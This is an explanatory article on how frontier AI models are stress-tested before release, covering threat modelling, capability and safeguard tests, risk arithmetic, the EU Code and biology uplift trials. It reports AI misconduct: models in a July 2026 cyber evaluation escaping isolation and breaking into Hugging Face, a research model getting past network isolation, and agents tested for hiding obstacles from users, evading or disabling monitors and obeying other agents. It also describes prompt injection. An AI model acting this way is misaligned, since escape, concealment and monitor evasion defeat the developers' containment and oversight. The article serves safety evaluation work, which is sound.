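# Scenario Planning and Stress Testing of Frontier AI Models Before Wide Release

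## What is tested before release, by whom and when

Before a frontier AI model reaches the public, developers and outside testers use scenario planning and stress testing to try to find out how its release could go badly. Frontier models are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time, built by companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The testers write a scenario, which describes a course of events with an actor, a goal, a setting and an outcome. They then build a stress test from it, which puts the model or its protections under conditions harder or rarer than ordinary use. The developer uses the results to decide whether to release the model widely (to the general public or any paying customer), to a smaller group, or to nobody for now.

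Developers cannot test everything that users will do with a frontier model. The model accepts any request that a user can put into words, and newer models also carry out tasks of many steps, operate other software, write and run code, and keep track of long conversations. Business Standard, an Indian newspaper that looked at the companies' safety tests in November 2026, points out that the reply to any single question may not reveal a risk, since a user can start with something harmless and gradually change its purpose. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that nobody can put a model into every possible environment, so the company relies on proxies, i.e. evaluations and observations in more constrained settings. The choice of scenarios therefore matters more than it would for a product whose uses could nearly all be tested. A good result holds for the conditions that the testers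 set up and, beyond them, only as far as those conditions resemble real use.

### Capability, propensity and safeguards

Evaluations, or tests, examine a model's capability, its propensity and whether its safeguards hold. Capability is what the model can do when someone makes it try its best, and propensity is what it tends to do when it is free to choose. Safeguards are anything that limits harm from a model in use, such as refusals, filters, monitoring and access limits. Testers can infer little about one of these from the others. For example, a model may be able to break into computer networks but never do so unasked, and a much weaker model may delete a user's files while tidying a folder.

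*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, a report by the US public broadcaster NPR, makes much the same division and describes how a developer might respond to each kind of finding. If a model is very good at hacking or biology, the developer may make it refuse certain tasks for the general public. If it lies or does things nobody assigned it, the developer may disclose the behaviour or postpone the release.

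The main worry with a capability test is that it will underestimate the model. A model may fail a task only because the testers gave it a poor prompt or too little time, and a determined user could later do better. The remedy, called elicitation, is to draw out the model's full capability with tools, prompts, extra training or more computing time. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a nonprofit that itself tests frontier models, found that seven of twelve company policies state an intention to do this. Testers also can't tell whether a model that refuses a question about pathogens could have answered it, so developers can measure capability on a helpful-only model, a version with reduced refusal training.

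OpenAI had a similar aim in its internal cyber evaluations of July 2026. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says the company ran models "with reduced safeguards to allow for full testing of cyber risks". Those models escaped their isolation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, so the practice is itself risky. The results describe a model that ordinary customers should not have access to, and are an estimate of what would be at stake if the safeguards failed.

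To test propensity, testers want the model as its users will get it, doing a realistic task, with nobody pushing it towards its limit. OpenAI keeps fixed sets of such tests and runs them on successive generations of models. The tests for GPT‑6.2, a recent model, check, among other things, whether agents (models that work through a task with tools, largely unattended) attack infrastructure outside their task, hide from the user an obstacle that stopped them, or carry out unauthorised requests from other agents. The company also monitors models doing real work, and it gives auditor agents a good deal of computing power to alter tasks repeatedly in search of misbehaviour. When an auditor finds a failure, testers learn that it can happen but not how often, because the auditor kept adjusting the conditions until the failure appeared.

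In red-teaming, specialists test a model's safeguards by trying to get past them. Google DeepMind combines this manual testing with automated tests on its Gemini models, Business Standard reports. Developers also need to test their monitoring this way. OpenAI has tested its monitors against recorded and simulated incidents, some of which involved AI agents trying to evade the monitors or switch them off.

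### Where the two ideas come from

strategy+business traces scenario planning to the late 1940s, when Herman Kahn, a young defence analyst at the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, started telling brief stories about how hostile nations might use nuclear weapons technology. Kahn did not think anyone could predict the future, but according to Farsight's *The Eccentric World of Herman Kahn*, he believed that people with the right tools could plan for it better.

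The oil company Shell brought the method into business. From 1967 a small group there, including Ted Newland and Pierre Wack, wrote long-term studies of alternative futures up to 2000, with help from the Hudson Institute, which Kahn had founded in 1961. According to Polytechnique Insights' *How Shell anticipated the 1973 oil crisis*, one purpose was to test whether the idea of "eternal growth" was viable. *Three Decades of Scenario Planning in Shell* (2005) presents Wack's argument that forecasts usually assume tomorrow will be much like today, so they do reasonably well in quiet times and fail at the major shifts, when a company needs them most. Shell chose to prepare for several futures rather than try to improve its forecasts.

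*Ghost in a Shell* (2021), a scholarly study of Shell's scenarios, proposes that the company also used them strategically, to respond to arguments about oil from OPEC, the organisation of oil-exporting countries, and from the Club of Rome, a group known for warning about the limits of growth. This matters for AI because whoever writes the scenarios has some say in which dangers look serious, and AI developers write many of their own.

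The modern stress test owes much to the banking crisis. *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program*, a speech by Bernanke (2009), then chairman of the US central bank, describes a simultaneous review of the 19 largest US bank holding companies, which ran from late February to early May 2009. Supervisors wanted to know whether each company could absorb its losses and remain strongly capitalised if the economy did worse than expected. The Federal Reserve and its fellow agencies used two scenarios. The baseline followed professional forecasts of the recession as of February 2009, and the "more adverse" scenario had a longer and more severe recession. Supervisors did not treat either scenario as a prediction, but estimated the range of losses each would cause over two years on the banks' loans, investments and trading positions. The GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, later reported that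 nine of the 19 had enough capital for the adverse case and ten had to raise more. Nine of those ten raised the money in the private market, and the tenth, GMAC, got it from the US Treasury.

AI testing has adopted the form of this exercise, with a stated shock, a level that the institution must reach, and a consequence if it falls short. It differs in two ways. The supervisors put every bank through the same two scenarios at the same time, whereas evaluators told NPR that their field has no uniform rules. Supervisors can also use a bank's books to estimate its losses under a recession that has not happened, but a model has no comparable accounts, so testers have to run it and see what it does.

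AI developers mostly do this work under other names. They write about evaluations, risk scenarios ("threat scenarios" in Meta's policy) and threat models, which describe who or what could cause harm with a model's help, and by which steps. The work became a public commitment in July 2023, when many leading companies committed to six practices that included model evaluations and red-teaming, according to the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*. That September, a company published the first frontier safety policy, a document in which a developer says how it will test for severe risks and what it will do about them. METR had counted twelve such policies by December 2025, and found that the dangers they most often covered were help with biological weapons, help with cyber attacks, and the automation of AI research itself.

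### From training to public use

Testing a model only just before launch would be late, because by then it has already run on the developer's computers and staff may have used it for weeks. To account for this, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards before deployment for a model that reaches the company's "High" level of dangerous capability, and during development for one that reaches "Critical". The developer therefore has to measure capability during training.

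OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before each move to the next stage. It is OpenAI's account of its own procedure, published after a summer of incidents. Nine of the twelve policies in METR's comparison deal with when and how often to test, so the general pattern extends beyond OpenAI.

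In the research stage, OpenAI trains, tests and uses models inside sandboxes, which are computing environments isolated from other systems. The company says that it cannot yet fully rely on a model's alignment (the degree to which it behaves as its developers intend) to prevent harm, so at this stage it relies heavily on containment. Frontier models train without live internet access, on virtual machines, behind network barriers. OpenAI also tests the sandboxes themselves by having teams of its strongest models continuously try to reach the internet or contact agents they should be separated from. According to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a report on the November post by the Chinese technology site IT之家, a research model in training got past its network isolation on 20 September 2026 and gained limited internet access, after which OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11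 days.

The remaining tests at this stage are of the model itself, which keeps changing as it is trained. Developers save versions of the model, called checkpoints, at various points in training, and a test result applies primarily to the checkpoint tested. If much training follows, the result may no longer describe the model that users get. During reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and reward, OpenAI tracks signs of misbehaviour across training steps and uses them in deciding whether to continue, change or pause the run. In September OpenAI went further, arguing in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any such run on a frontier model.

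Internal deployment begins when employees use the model for practical work. According to IT之家, they can give it access to the wider internet and to the company's Slack messages, code and internal infrastructure, and the risk rises with that access. At this stage, OpenAI relies more on the model's alignment, system-level controls and live monitoring. The evidence also typically shifts from designed tests to observations of the model doing real tasks.

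OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case in which limited, monitored use by some staff revealed failures that pre-deployment evaluations had missed. The model was built to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new evaluations, trained the model further and built a monitor that follows whole sequences of actions, since a sequence could be unacceptable even if each step looked acceptable. It then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged what they missed to be of low severity and restored limited access for staff.

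The episode is good evidence that fixed tests miss problems, but weaker evidence that the repaired system was safe, because the replay was small and the company graded its own misses. OpenAI acknowledges that internal use has blind spots too, including that monitors miss some misbehaviour, that blocking an action hides what the model would have done next, and that AI researchers use the model for different work than the public does. Internal use is also arguably a kind of release, since a model with access to real systems can do damage before any customer has seen it.

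External deployment makes the model available to people and organisations more broadly. Tests just before it should cover the product as customers will use it, with its refusals, filters and monitors in place. A developer can lower the stakes through a staged release, which opens the model to successively larger groups with a review before each step. Testing continues after release, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* counts post-release monitoring, and experience with other models already in use, among the sources of its risk assessments. Models do not always move forward through the stages. Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute described to NPR a cycle of tests, fixes and further tests before the release decision, and OpenAI has held back at least one model, GPT‑6.1 Astra, because the model needed more time to meet the company's safety standards.

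### The testers and their documents

Developers still do much of this testing. They have the model first and know most about it, but they also have a product to sell, which is one reason to bring in outside evaluators. These evaluators work under agreements with a developer and often specialise. SecureBio, a nonprofit, examines what models can do in biology, and METR tests, among other things, how well models work on their own. On 16 November 2026 OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced arrangements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the four will have access to internal resources such as checkpoints, source code and training data, depending on what each assessment needs. Governments also have testing bodies, such as the UK's AI Security Institute. The head of Fathom, a nonprofit that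 promotes independent checks on AI companies, told NPR that the field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide.

Most readers will see the test results in a system card, a report that the developer publishes with a model and that also describes the tests and the safeguards in place. NPR notes that system cards can give few details about how the results were produced. Some outside evaluators publish their full reports on their own websites, so readers can compare them with the system card. A safety case is a more ambitious document that makes a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The aviation and nuclear power industries use safety cases. OpenAI calls them an "aspirational north star" for AI training, but doubts that anyone can yet make them as rigorous for AI as they are in those industries.

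## Choosing scenarios: from a feared outcome to a test

Before developers can test a model for harm, they have to decide which harms they fear and work out how the model could contribute to them. The usual method is threat modelling, which AI developers borrowed from cybersecurity and national security. Analysts set out the actors and steps that could lead to a harm and try to find the hardest step. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes two ways to begin. Analysts can start with a catastrophe, such as a cyber attack that crashes a financial market, and ask how a model might help to bring it about. They can also start with something the model does well and ask how people could misuse it, or how it could go wrong by accident. The Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI,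 finds that good threat modelling usually combines the two.

### From an outcome to a test at Meta

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* (version 2, April 2026) begins with the outcome, on the grounds that the catastrophes worth preventing change more slowly than model capabilities. Work on a new model starts with a stage called "anticipate", in which staff write down what they expect the model to be able to do, how much computing power it will need, what kinds of input and output it will handle and how they plan to release it. They then look for existing models, from Meta or other companies, that are similar on these points. Meta also runs its tests on these models, which it calls a "reference class", so that it can compare the new model with them during training. An unexpected result can prompt further tests.

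The company also holds workshops with internal and outside experts to look for new catastrophic outcomes or new routes to known ones. For certain risks, the experts must include government officials, because only they have the necessary knowledge. An outcome is included in the framework if it meets four criteria. It must have a causal path, at least one part of which testers can simulate. The harm must be large and devastating. People must not already be able to cause it at that scale or cost without general-purpose AI. The effects must be immediate or impossible to remedy.

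Fraud illustrates the remaining steps. Meta wants to prevent large-scale casualties or significant financial loss through long-running scams and extortion. In the threat scenario, organised scam operations automate most of their work, from choosing victims and winning their trust to moving the money, at much lower cost or in much less time than today. Staff and outside experts then study how fraud currently works to find the biggest obstacles fraudsters face. The framework gives examples of "enabling capabilities" that would remove these obstacles, including the ability to run tens of thousands of realistic accounts with hardly any human help. For each such capability, Meta builds a test and sets a score at which it will rate the model a high risk for the planned type of release.

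Whether a model makes a step easier depends on what it is compared with. When Meta decides which outcomes to include, it compares against a world without general-purpose AI. In its uplift studies, which measure how much better people do with the new model, the comparison group may use existing AI models as well as textbooks and the internet. A new model could therefore add little to what rival models already offer and still belong to a group of models that together have made an attack much easier. Meta has also lowered the amount of help that counts. Its 2025 framework focused mainly on models that would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, while the 2026 version covers models that would "substantially contribute" to one, meaning that they would be a material factor in it. A model that made an attack far cheaper without being essential to it could have passed under the old wording and would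 probably fail under the new one.

The tests that take the least effort come first. In the cyber domain, Meta starts with simple hacking puzzles. If a model's chance of solving a puzzle within ten tries is below 75% in every category, the company concludes that the risk is moderate at most and stops there. A model that reaches 75% in any category gets a provisional rating of "high", and Meta will not release it in the planned form until it has gone through harder and more realistic tests. Stopping after a low score saves effort, but it relies on the simple skill really being necessary for the attack, and on the testers having got the model to perform as well as it can.

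Meta does not publish every step in each scenario, or every capability those steps require, because it is still working out how to balance transparency against security. The caution is understandable, but it means outsiders can judge only whether the outcomes are sensible, not whether the company has found the right obstacle.

### Comparison, bottlenecks and simulation

Testers do not need a detailed scenario for every model. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a survey of practice among the Forum's members, describes a quicker method, the relative capability assessment, which compares a new model with one the developer has already examined. If the new model does consistently worse on biology benchmarks (standardised sets of questions or tasks) than a model already judged safe without special safeguards, the developer can infer that the new model is also safe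 in that respect. If it does about as well as a model that needed safeguards, the same safeguards should be enough. The comparison takes days because most of the benchmarks run automatically.

The comparison works best for models well below the level of concern. Near that level, a small gain on a benchmark could reflect real progress towards a dangerous ability. The comparison can also fail when a model gains a new kind of ability that the old benchmarks did not measure, such as operating a computer. If the best models already score nearly full marks, the benchmark cannot distinguish between them.

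In a bottleneck assessment, experts name the skills whose absence currently prevents the harm, and testers check whether the model supplies them. For example, if experts think novices fail to make biological weapons mainly because they lack practical laboratory skills, testers would measure whether the model helps novices follow laboratory procedures, using safe stand-ins for anything dangerous. If the model helps little, the obstacle would remain even if everyone had access to it. Testers often use human expert performance as the threshold. This assumes that novices working well below expert level pose no unacceptable risk, which may not be true for every threat. According to the Frontier Model Forum, such an assessment can take a few days to a couple of weeks for a model near the level of concern.

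The main weakness is that the experts may have picked the wrong obstacle. A model that is useless at inventing a new threat might still help a great deal with building a known one. Attackers can also combine two models, one good at ideas and another good at carrying them out, even though each would fail the test on its own.

In a threat simulation assessment, people, or the model itself, go through a substantial part of the scenario from start to finish, so testers do not need to name a bottleneck. For misuse by people, testers typically compare a group that has the model with a group that has ordinary resources. The Forum considers this the most direct measure of risk available, but it is slow and expensive. It also simplifies the task, because the organisers provide the laboratory, the materials and a clear goal, which a real attacker would have to find. Developers may therefore do better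 to run such studies periodically, for AI in general, than for each release.

### What a scenario has to specify

Before anyone can build a test from a scenario, the scenario has to specify who the actor is, what access the actor has to the model, which tools the model can use, where the model is working, and whether the developer could undo the release.

The actor's skill matters because a model may teach a novice a great deal but a specialist nothing. Meta therefore treats low- and moderate-skill actors seeking known weapons of medium impact separately from well-resourced, highly skilled groups seeking something worse. How far testers should push the model also depends on the actor's resources. Someone with little money will rely on common tricks for getting around refusals, while a sophisticated group may be able to remove the model's restrictions altogether.

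With a chat product, the user is usually the one who acts, so misuse scenarios mostly concern what a person could do with the model's answers. Testers can assume an adversary who can type anything but can't alter the model. If something goes wrong, the developer can tighten its filters or withdraw the product.

An autonomous agent needs a different set of scenarios because it takes actions itself. It may do damage that nobody asked for, and a third party may hijack it through prompt injection, by hiding instructions in a web page or document that the agent will read. The setting matters a good deal, because a mistake that would be trivial in an empty test folder may be serious in a company's live database. Meta thinks loss of control could be similarly likely in any type of deployment, including one limited to its own staff.

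When a developer publishes a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, anyone can download it, run it on their own machines and train it further. Meta's testers assume an adversary who does this. Meta says that before such a release it will train the model on the dangerous subject to estimate the most it could do. The developer's filters and account bans don't protect copies running elsewhere, and the developer can't recall those copies. Testers also have to allow for better tools and techniques that appear later. The Frontier Model Forum notes that abilities out of reach at launch may become accessible within months.

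A developer that can quickly change or withdraw a hosted model can learn from early use, which helps with harms that build up gradually but does little against a sudden, severe one.

### Why the hardest step matters most

A simple calculation shows why testers spend so much effort on bottlenecks. All the numbers here are invented. Suppose that an attack has four steps, and that each step has a certain chance of success given that the earlier ones have succeeded. These are conditional probabilities, and multiplying them gives the chance that the whole attack succeeds:

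0.9 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.036, or 3.6%.

If a model raises the third step from 0.1 to 0.4, the total rises to 0.144, four times as high. If it instead raises the first step from 0.9 to 0.99, the total rises to 0.0396, only 1.1 times as high. In general, help with a single step can raise that step's chance to at most 1, so it can multiply the total by at most 1 divided by the step's original chance.

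| Step | Chance without the model (invented) | Most that help with this step alone can multiply the total |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| Second | 0.5 | 2 |
| Third | 0.1 | 10 |
| Fourth | 0.8 | 1.25 |

A model that answers many questions about the first step may look alarming but add almost nothing to the risk, while one that gives modest help with the third step could be dangerous.

Testing only the bottleneck can miss risk that the model adds at the easier steps. Suppose the model doesn't help with the third step but raises the others' chances of success to 0.99, 0.75 and 0.96. The gains multiply (1.1 × 1.5 × 1.2), and the attack becomes nearly twice as likely to succeed.

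Repeated attempts can also change which step is hardest. If an attacker can try a step ten times, with an independent 10% chance of success each time, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. A difficult step is therefore an obstacle only if failure has consequences for the attacker, such as losing money, using up scarce materials or risking arrest. A model that makes attempts easier to repeat could weaken the obstacle without making any single attempt more likely to work.

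To get from the chance of success to the harm one should expect, analysts need two more terms:

expected harm = number of attempts × probability of success × severity.

With 50 attempts a year, a 3.6% chance of success and $20 million of damage per success, the expected damage is $36 million a year. The model's help on the third step raises this to $144 million. If the model also leads twice as many people to try, it rises to $288 million.

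Testing can measure only part of this. It works best for measuring how much the model changes the chance of success at a particular step, under the conditions of the test. It provides much less evidence about a real attacker's chance of success without the model, so analysts need past cases, intelligence or expert judgement to estimate that. Tests of a model cannot count the people who want to cause harm or predict how many more will try. Severity depends largely on the victims' defences and on how quickly others respond, but the model can affect it too. Some of Meta's threat scenarios concern help with making an otherwise weak attack more damaging, which testers can examine. The Frontier Model Forum suggests combining measured uplift with estimates of the other terms, but acknowledges there is no agreed way to do so.

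Engineers in other industries have long done such calculations, which they call probabilistic risk assessment. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes the method's two main diagrams. An event tree starts from an initial event and traces its possible consequences, so the four-step attack is a single path through one. A fault tree starts from the final failure and works backwards to everything that could have caused it. The fault tree is a useful check on the event tree, because blocking one route to a disaster does little good if another is nearly as easy.

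Campos and colleagues also propose a way to connect test scores to probabilities. In a structured survey, experts could identify which hacking tasks a model would have to master to raise a criminal group's chance of getting malware into a large company by ten percentage points. Those tasks would then become the test. Its scores would at least have a stated real-world meaning, though that meaning would be only as reliable as the experts' guesses.

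Probabilistic risk assessment must be adapted for AI. An engineer can divide a power station into parts and combine their known failure rates. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) point out that a modern model cannot be divided this way and may fail in ways its designers did not foresee. They recommend estimating likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, and recording the evidence and assumptions behind each estimate. Exact figures would give false comfort. If each of the four probabilities in the four-step example is really half the stated value, the combined probability is sixteen times too high. The calculation is more reliable for comparing steps and seeing which assumption matters most than for forecasting.

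### What the EU Code of Practice asks for

The European Union has now made scenarios and risk modelling part of an official procedure. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is voluntary, and companies can sign it and use it to show that they comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. Its safety and security chapter covers "systemic risks" from the most advanced models. The experts who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would fall under the chapter's obligations, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*.

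A company that signs must list the risks its model could pose, taking account of general research, what it knows about similar models, and records of serious incidents and near misses. It must then examine the nature and sources of those risks and decide which are systemic. A few specified risks count as systemic whatever the company concludes.

The Code requires the company to develop scenarios for every systemic risk. These must be "appropriate", including in their number and level of detail, but the Code sets no minimum and doesn't specify which actors or kinds of access to consider. The company must then build on the scenarios to model the risk, using methods that are at least state of the art, and estimate the probability and severity of harm. The estimate can be a number or a rating such as "moderate".

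The Code is stricter about what companies must tell the regulator. Before putting a model on the market, a company must send the EU's AI Office a report that describes how it identified risks, what its risk modelling found, and how it assumed people would use the model. The report must also include at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. This gives officials a fair chance of noticing a poorly developed scenario or an unsuitable test. Whether they object will depend on how they interpret "appropriate" and "state of the art", and on the separate rules for deciding whether a risk is acceptable.

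### Which dangers are on the lists

The largest developers broadly agree on which dangers are worst. In its 2025 survey of thresholds, the Frontier Model Forum found that every member's framework covered at least two of three areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; advanced cyber attacks; and advanced autonomous behaviour, including the automation of AI research. METR found a similar pattern when it compared twelve company policies.

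The agreement is looser than the shared headings suggest. Meta has full threat scenarios for cyber attacks, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control, but lists nuclear and radiological weapons only as an area for further study. Meta argues that lack of materials holds people back more than lack of expert knowledge. It puts physical autonomy, such as a model directing a swarm of drones, in the same group of emerging risks because the tests for it are immature.

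Frameworks differ more on whether to include manipulation, and some American companies have left it out. OpenAI removed persuasion from the categories tracked in its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, while Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own framework that September. The EU Code's specified risks include harmful manipulation alongside the three more familiar dangers. In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese research institute, and the consultancy Concordia AI published a framework that covers large-scale persuasion as well as cyber attacks, biological threats and loss of control. Its broader classification of risks also includes accidents and effects on society as a whole.

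Harm to individual users and slow effects on society mostly fall outside the company frameworks, partly because of the selection criteria. Emotional dependence on a chatbot or a gradual loss of skills at work develops slowly and may be partly reversible, so it would fail the requirement that harm be immediate or impossible to remedy. Meta says it deals with such harms through other safety processes. The Frontier Model Forum adds that people in different countries broadly agree about extreme risks, whereas culture may shape how they see other risks. These are reasonable grounds for treating mass-casualty scenarios differently. But the criteria barely address how common a harm will be, so a developer could follow its framework faithfully and still release a product that slightly harms millions of people.

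### Failures that nobody imagined

A common objection to this approach is that developers can test only for failures that somebody has thought of. Meta concedes in a footnote that it can't claim to have anticipated every threat scenario and that there may always be "unknown unknowns". Its criteria make the problem somewhat worse, since an outcome can enter the framework only if testers can simulate a path to it. For loss of control, the company says it concentrates on outcomes for which its threat models are more mature and measurable, but those outcomes may not be the most dangerous.

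One response is to search more systematically. Wisakanto and colleagues have assessors work through the aspects of a system, including its capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields and the actions open to it, and ask what hazards each could create. The assessors also trace how those hazards could affect society, working both forward from the hazards and backward from the effects. This should catch dangers that a group of experts convened to discuss bioweapons would overlook. The method still depends on having the right list of aspects, and Wisakanto and colleagues accept that no current method can guarantee safety.

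Meta's treatment of loss of control suggests another way to search for scenarios, which is to ask how a model could defeat the controls on it. Meta concluded that many routes to catastrophe pass through the failure of the same few controls, so it does not try to list every catastrophe an uncontrolled model might cause. It currently concentrates on two controls, its ability to understand a model before deployment and its ability to monitor the model in operation. This is a stronger answer to the objection, because testers can check whether a monitor works without knowing what the model would do if the monitor failed. The approach can still fail if a route to disaster bypasses both controls. Meta is already studying one candidate, in which people gradually come to depend on AI too heavily to supervise it properly.

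Developers can also bring in people who did not write the scenarios. Campos and colleagues want both internal and outside teams to do open-ended red-teaming, in which testers explore the model without a fixed list of risks. Their example is models that can read very long documents. An analyst who considered only what such a model learned in training could miss that it might become dangerous by using material a user supplied later. The EU Code requires some open-ended testing for the same reason, and automated auditors can now search simulated conversations for failures that nobody listed. Outside experts are only a partial remedy, because many have read the same research and Meta reports considerable disagreement among them about which capabilities will emerge and when.

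Incident records avoid some of these difficulties because they contain events that happened, whether or not anyone had thought them plausible. OpenAI's cyber evaluation of July 2026, in which models escaped and broke into Hugging Face, gave every developer reason to write scenarios in which the test causes the damage. Near misses are particularly valuable because they show how harm could occur before much has been done. But someone has to notice and report them, and incident records can't include a catastrophe that has never happened.

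The objection is therefore strongest where a developer cannot correct its mistakes. If the model is hosted, the developer can turn an unforeseen failure into a new scenario and change or withdraw the model before many more people encounter the problem. If the weights are public, the developer can add the scenario to the tests for its next model but cannot change the copies people have already downloaded.

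## Misuse scenarios: weapons, cyber attacks and the safeguards against them

Someone can deliberately misuse a model only if it is able to help with the harm and they can get that help despite the developer's safeguards. Developers usually test the model's ability on a helpful-only version and the safeguards on the product as sold.

### From quiz questions to controlled trials

Tests of what a model could contribute to an attack range from automatic question sets to trials with people that take weeks or months. Testers, including those at Meta, usually start with the automatic tests, which can show that a weak model would contribute little but are much less conclusive for a strong one.

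| Kind of test | How it works | What a low result can rule out | What a high result leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge questions | The model answers questions with known answers | That the model has the specialist knowledge a scenario needs | Whether anyone could put the knowledge to use |
| Set tasks | The model does one piece of work, such as finding a flaw in a program | That it can supply that step | Whether the other steps would still stop an attacker |
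| Long agent tasks | The model uses tools to work through many linked steps | That it can complete the whole chain alone in the test setting | Whether it would succeed outside that setting |
| Expert exercises | Specialists develop a scenario with the model, and experts grade the results | That it adds much to what specialists already know | Whether the plans would work in practice |
| Controlled trials | One group works with the model and a similar group without it | That it gives people like the participants a large advantage | How other people, or people with newer models, would do |

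The third column holds only if the testers got the model to do its best.

Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 lists a wide range of tests run on Opus 4, including questions about biological weapons, virology tasks, work with experts and trials with people. The company could not rule out that Opus 4 would give the level of help it was worried about, so it released the model with stronger safeguards.

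By September 2026, the cheaper tests could rule out very little risk. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers one model that the company offers in two forms. Fable is open to everyone and blocks many requests about biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos has looser safeguards and is for vetted organisations. On virology questions that include images, Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58, compared with an average of 0.221 for human experts. On two long virology tasks it scored 0.81 and 0.87, above the 0.80 that Anthropic treats as notable. These results are of little help in judging how dangerous the model is, but they mean that the company can't use the tests to argue that it is harmless.

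Some automated tests are also poor measures of the capabilities they are meant to assess. In one, a model designs DNA sequences and a program grades them against five criteria. Mythos 5.1 met all five for one of ten targets, but Anthropic warns that the grading can reject valid designs and pass ones that would not work, and the company plans to retire the test. In a test of online influence campaigns, a helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored in the range that Anthropic associates with a threshold for harmful manipulation. The company called the result inconclusive because models now score near the maximum and the people they try to influence are simulated.

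Anthropic has two capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, and it requires stronger safeguards for models that reach them. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a known weapon capable of catastrophic damage. It is hard to be fully confident whether a model has passed this threshold, so the company treats its recent models as if they had. Precise measurement is less urgent because the safeguards are already in place.

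### What a trial with novices found

Hong and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models help novices in a laboratory in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Their trial had 153 participants, and they describe it as the largest public randomised trial of its kind. Earlier hands-on studies were rare, and most were small or short. The researchers randomly assigned participants to a group that could use AI models from mid-2025 or one that had to rely on the internet. The tasks together stood in for a longer virology procedure. The researchers registered their design in advance, had independent judges assess the results, and fixed their statistical analysis before they learned who was in which group.

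The main measure was whether a participant completed the whole procedure. About four people (5.2%) in the group with AI did, compared with about five (6.6%) in the group without it.

The trial can rule out a very large effect but not a moderate one. If AI models of that period had turned most novices into competent laboratory workers, far more than four people would have finished. But if the models had doubled the completion rate, from five people to ten, a trial of this size would more likely than not have failed to show a statistically significant difference.

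Hong and colleagues also pooled the individual tasks, which gave them more successes to count. They estimated that participants with AI were about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models may therefore have moderately reduced a novice's chances or more than doubled them. The uncertainty grows when tasks follow one another. If the same multiplier applied to three steps in a row, and none of them was close to certain without AI, the chance of completing all three would change by a factor of between 0.4 (0.74³) and 18 (2.62³). This is only an illustration, but it shows why a finding of no significant difference doesn't rule out added risk.

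The trial is weak evidence about the models of 2026, which know more and can do much more of the work themselves, so a novice may no longer have to know which questions to ask. But higher test scores don't necessarily mean that users get better results. Hong and colleagues point out that benchmarks can't show whether novices can get expert-level answers from a model and apply them over a long project. Similarly, Anthropic's testers noticed that Mythos 5.1 made errors of scale and presented guesses as figures, and that users who knew how to challenge it caught the errors more often than those who didn't. A novice could still fail with a much better model, and measuring how often would require a new trial.

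A cheaper kind of trial stops at a written plan. For Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model, Anthropic had participants write virology protocols with the model's help, and graders counted the critical failures. According to *Section 2*, an online summary of that part of the system card, participants using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, against 6.6 for those using the older Opus 4.6, and nobody produced a complete protocol. But participants using the even older Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6, which was better than the Opus 4.6 result. Differences of about one failure may be due to chance or to who took part. Writing a plan also doesn't test the manual skill that the laboratory trial tested.

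### Whether a model can replace a rare expert

Anthropic's higher threshold, CB-2, covers weapons that nobody has made before. The company assumes that the main obstacle to making them is a shortage of people with the right expertise. A model reaches CB-2 if a well-resourced team could use it in place of one of a small number of world-leading specialists, from designing the weapon through to using it. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists an update to this threshold that year.

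Set tasks now provide little reassurance at this level either. Dyno Therapeutics, a biotechnology company, supplied a task that gives people or models a small set of RNA sequences with measured scores. They must predict the scores of other sequences and design new ones that should score highly. The data are unpublished, so a model can't have memorised the answers. Dyno had already given the task to 57 people from the top of the US job market for machine learning in biology. On average, Mythos 5.1 predicted scores better than 90% of them, and one of its eight attempts beat the best person. Anthropic considers such skill necessary for designing a new weapon but nowhere near sufficient.

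The decision therefore depends largely on the judgment of people who have worked with the model. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had specialists in chemical and biological defence, virology and biosecurity develop catastrophic scenarios with the model and grade its help from 0 to 4. A 2 means the model saves an expert meaningful time, and a 4 means it offers insight that only a world-leading expert could provide. The biologists' median grade was 2. Two of the chemists thought the model was comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while a third gave it 0. The chemists' disagreement shows how much the score depends on who is grading. No expert Anthropic has used has yet given any model a 4.

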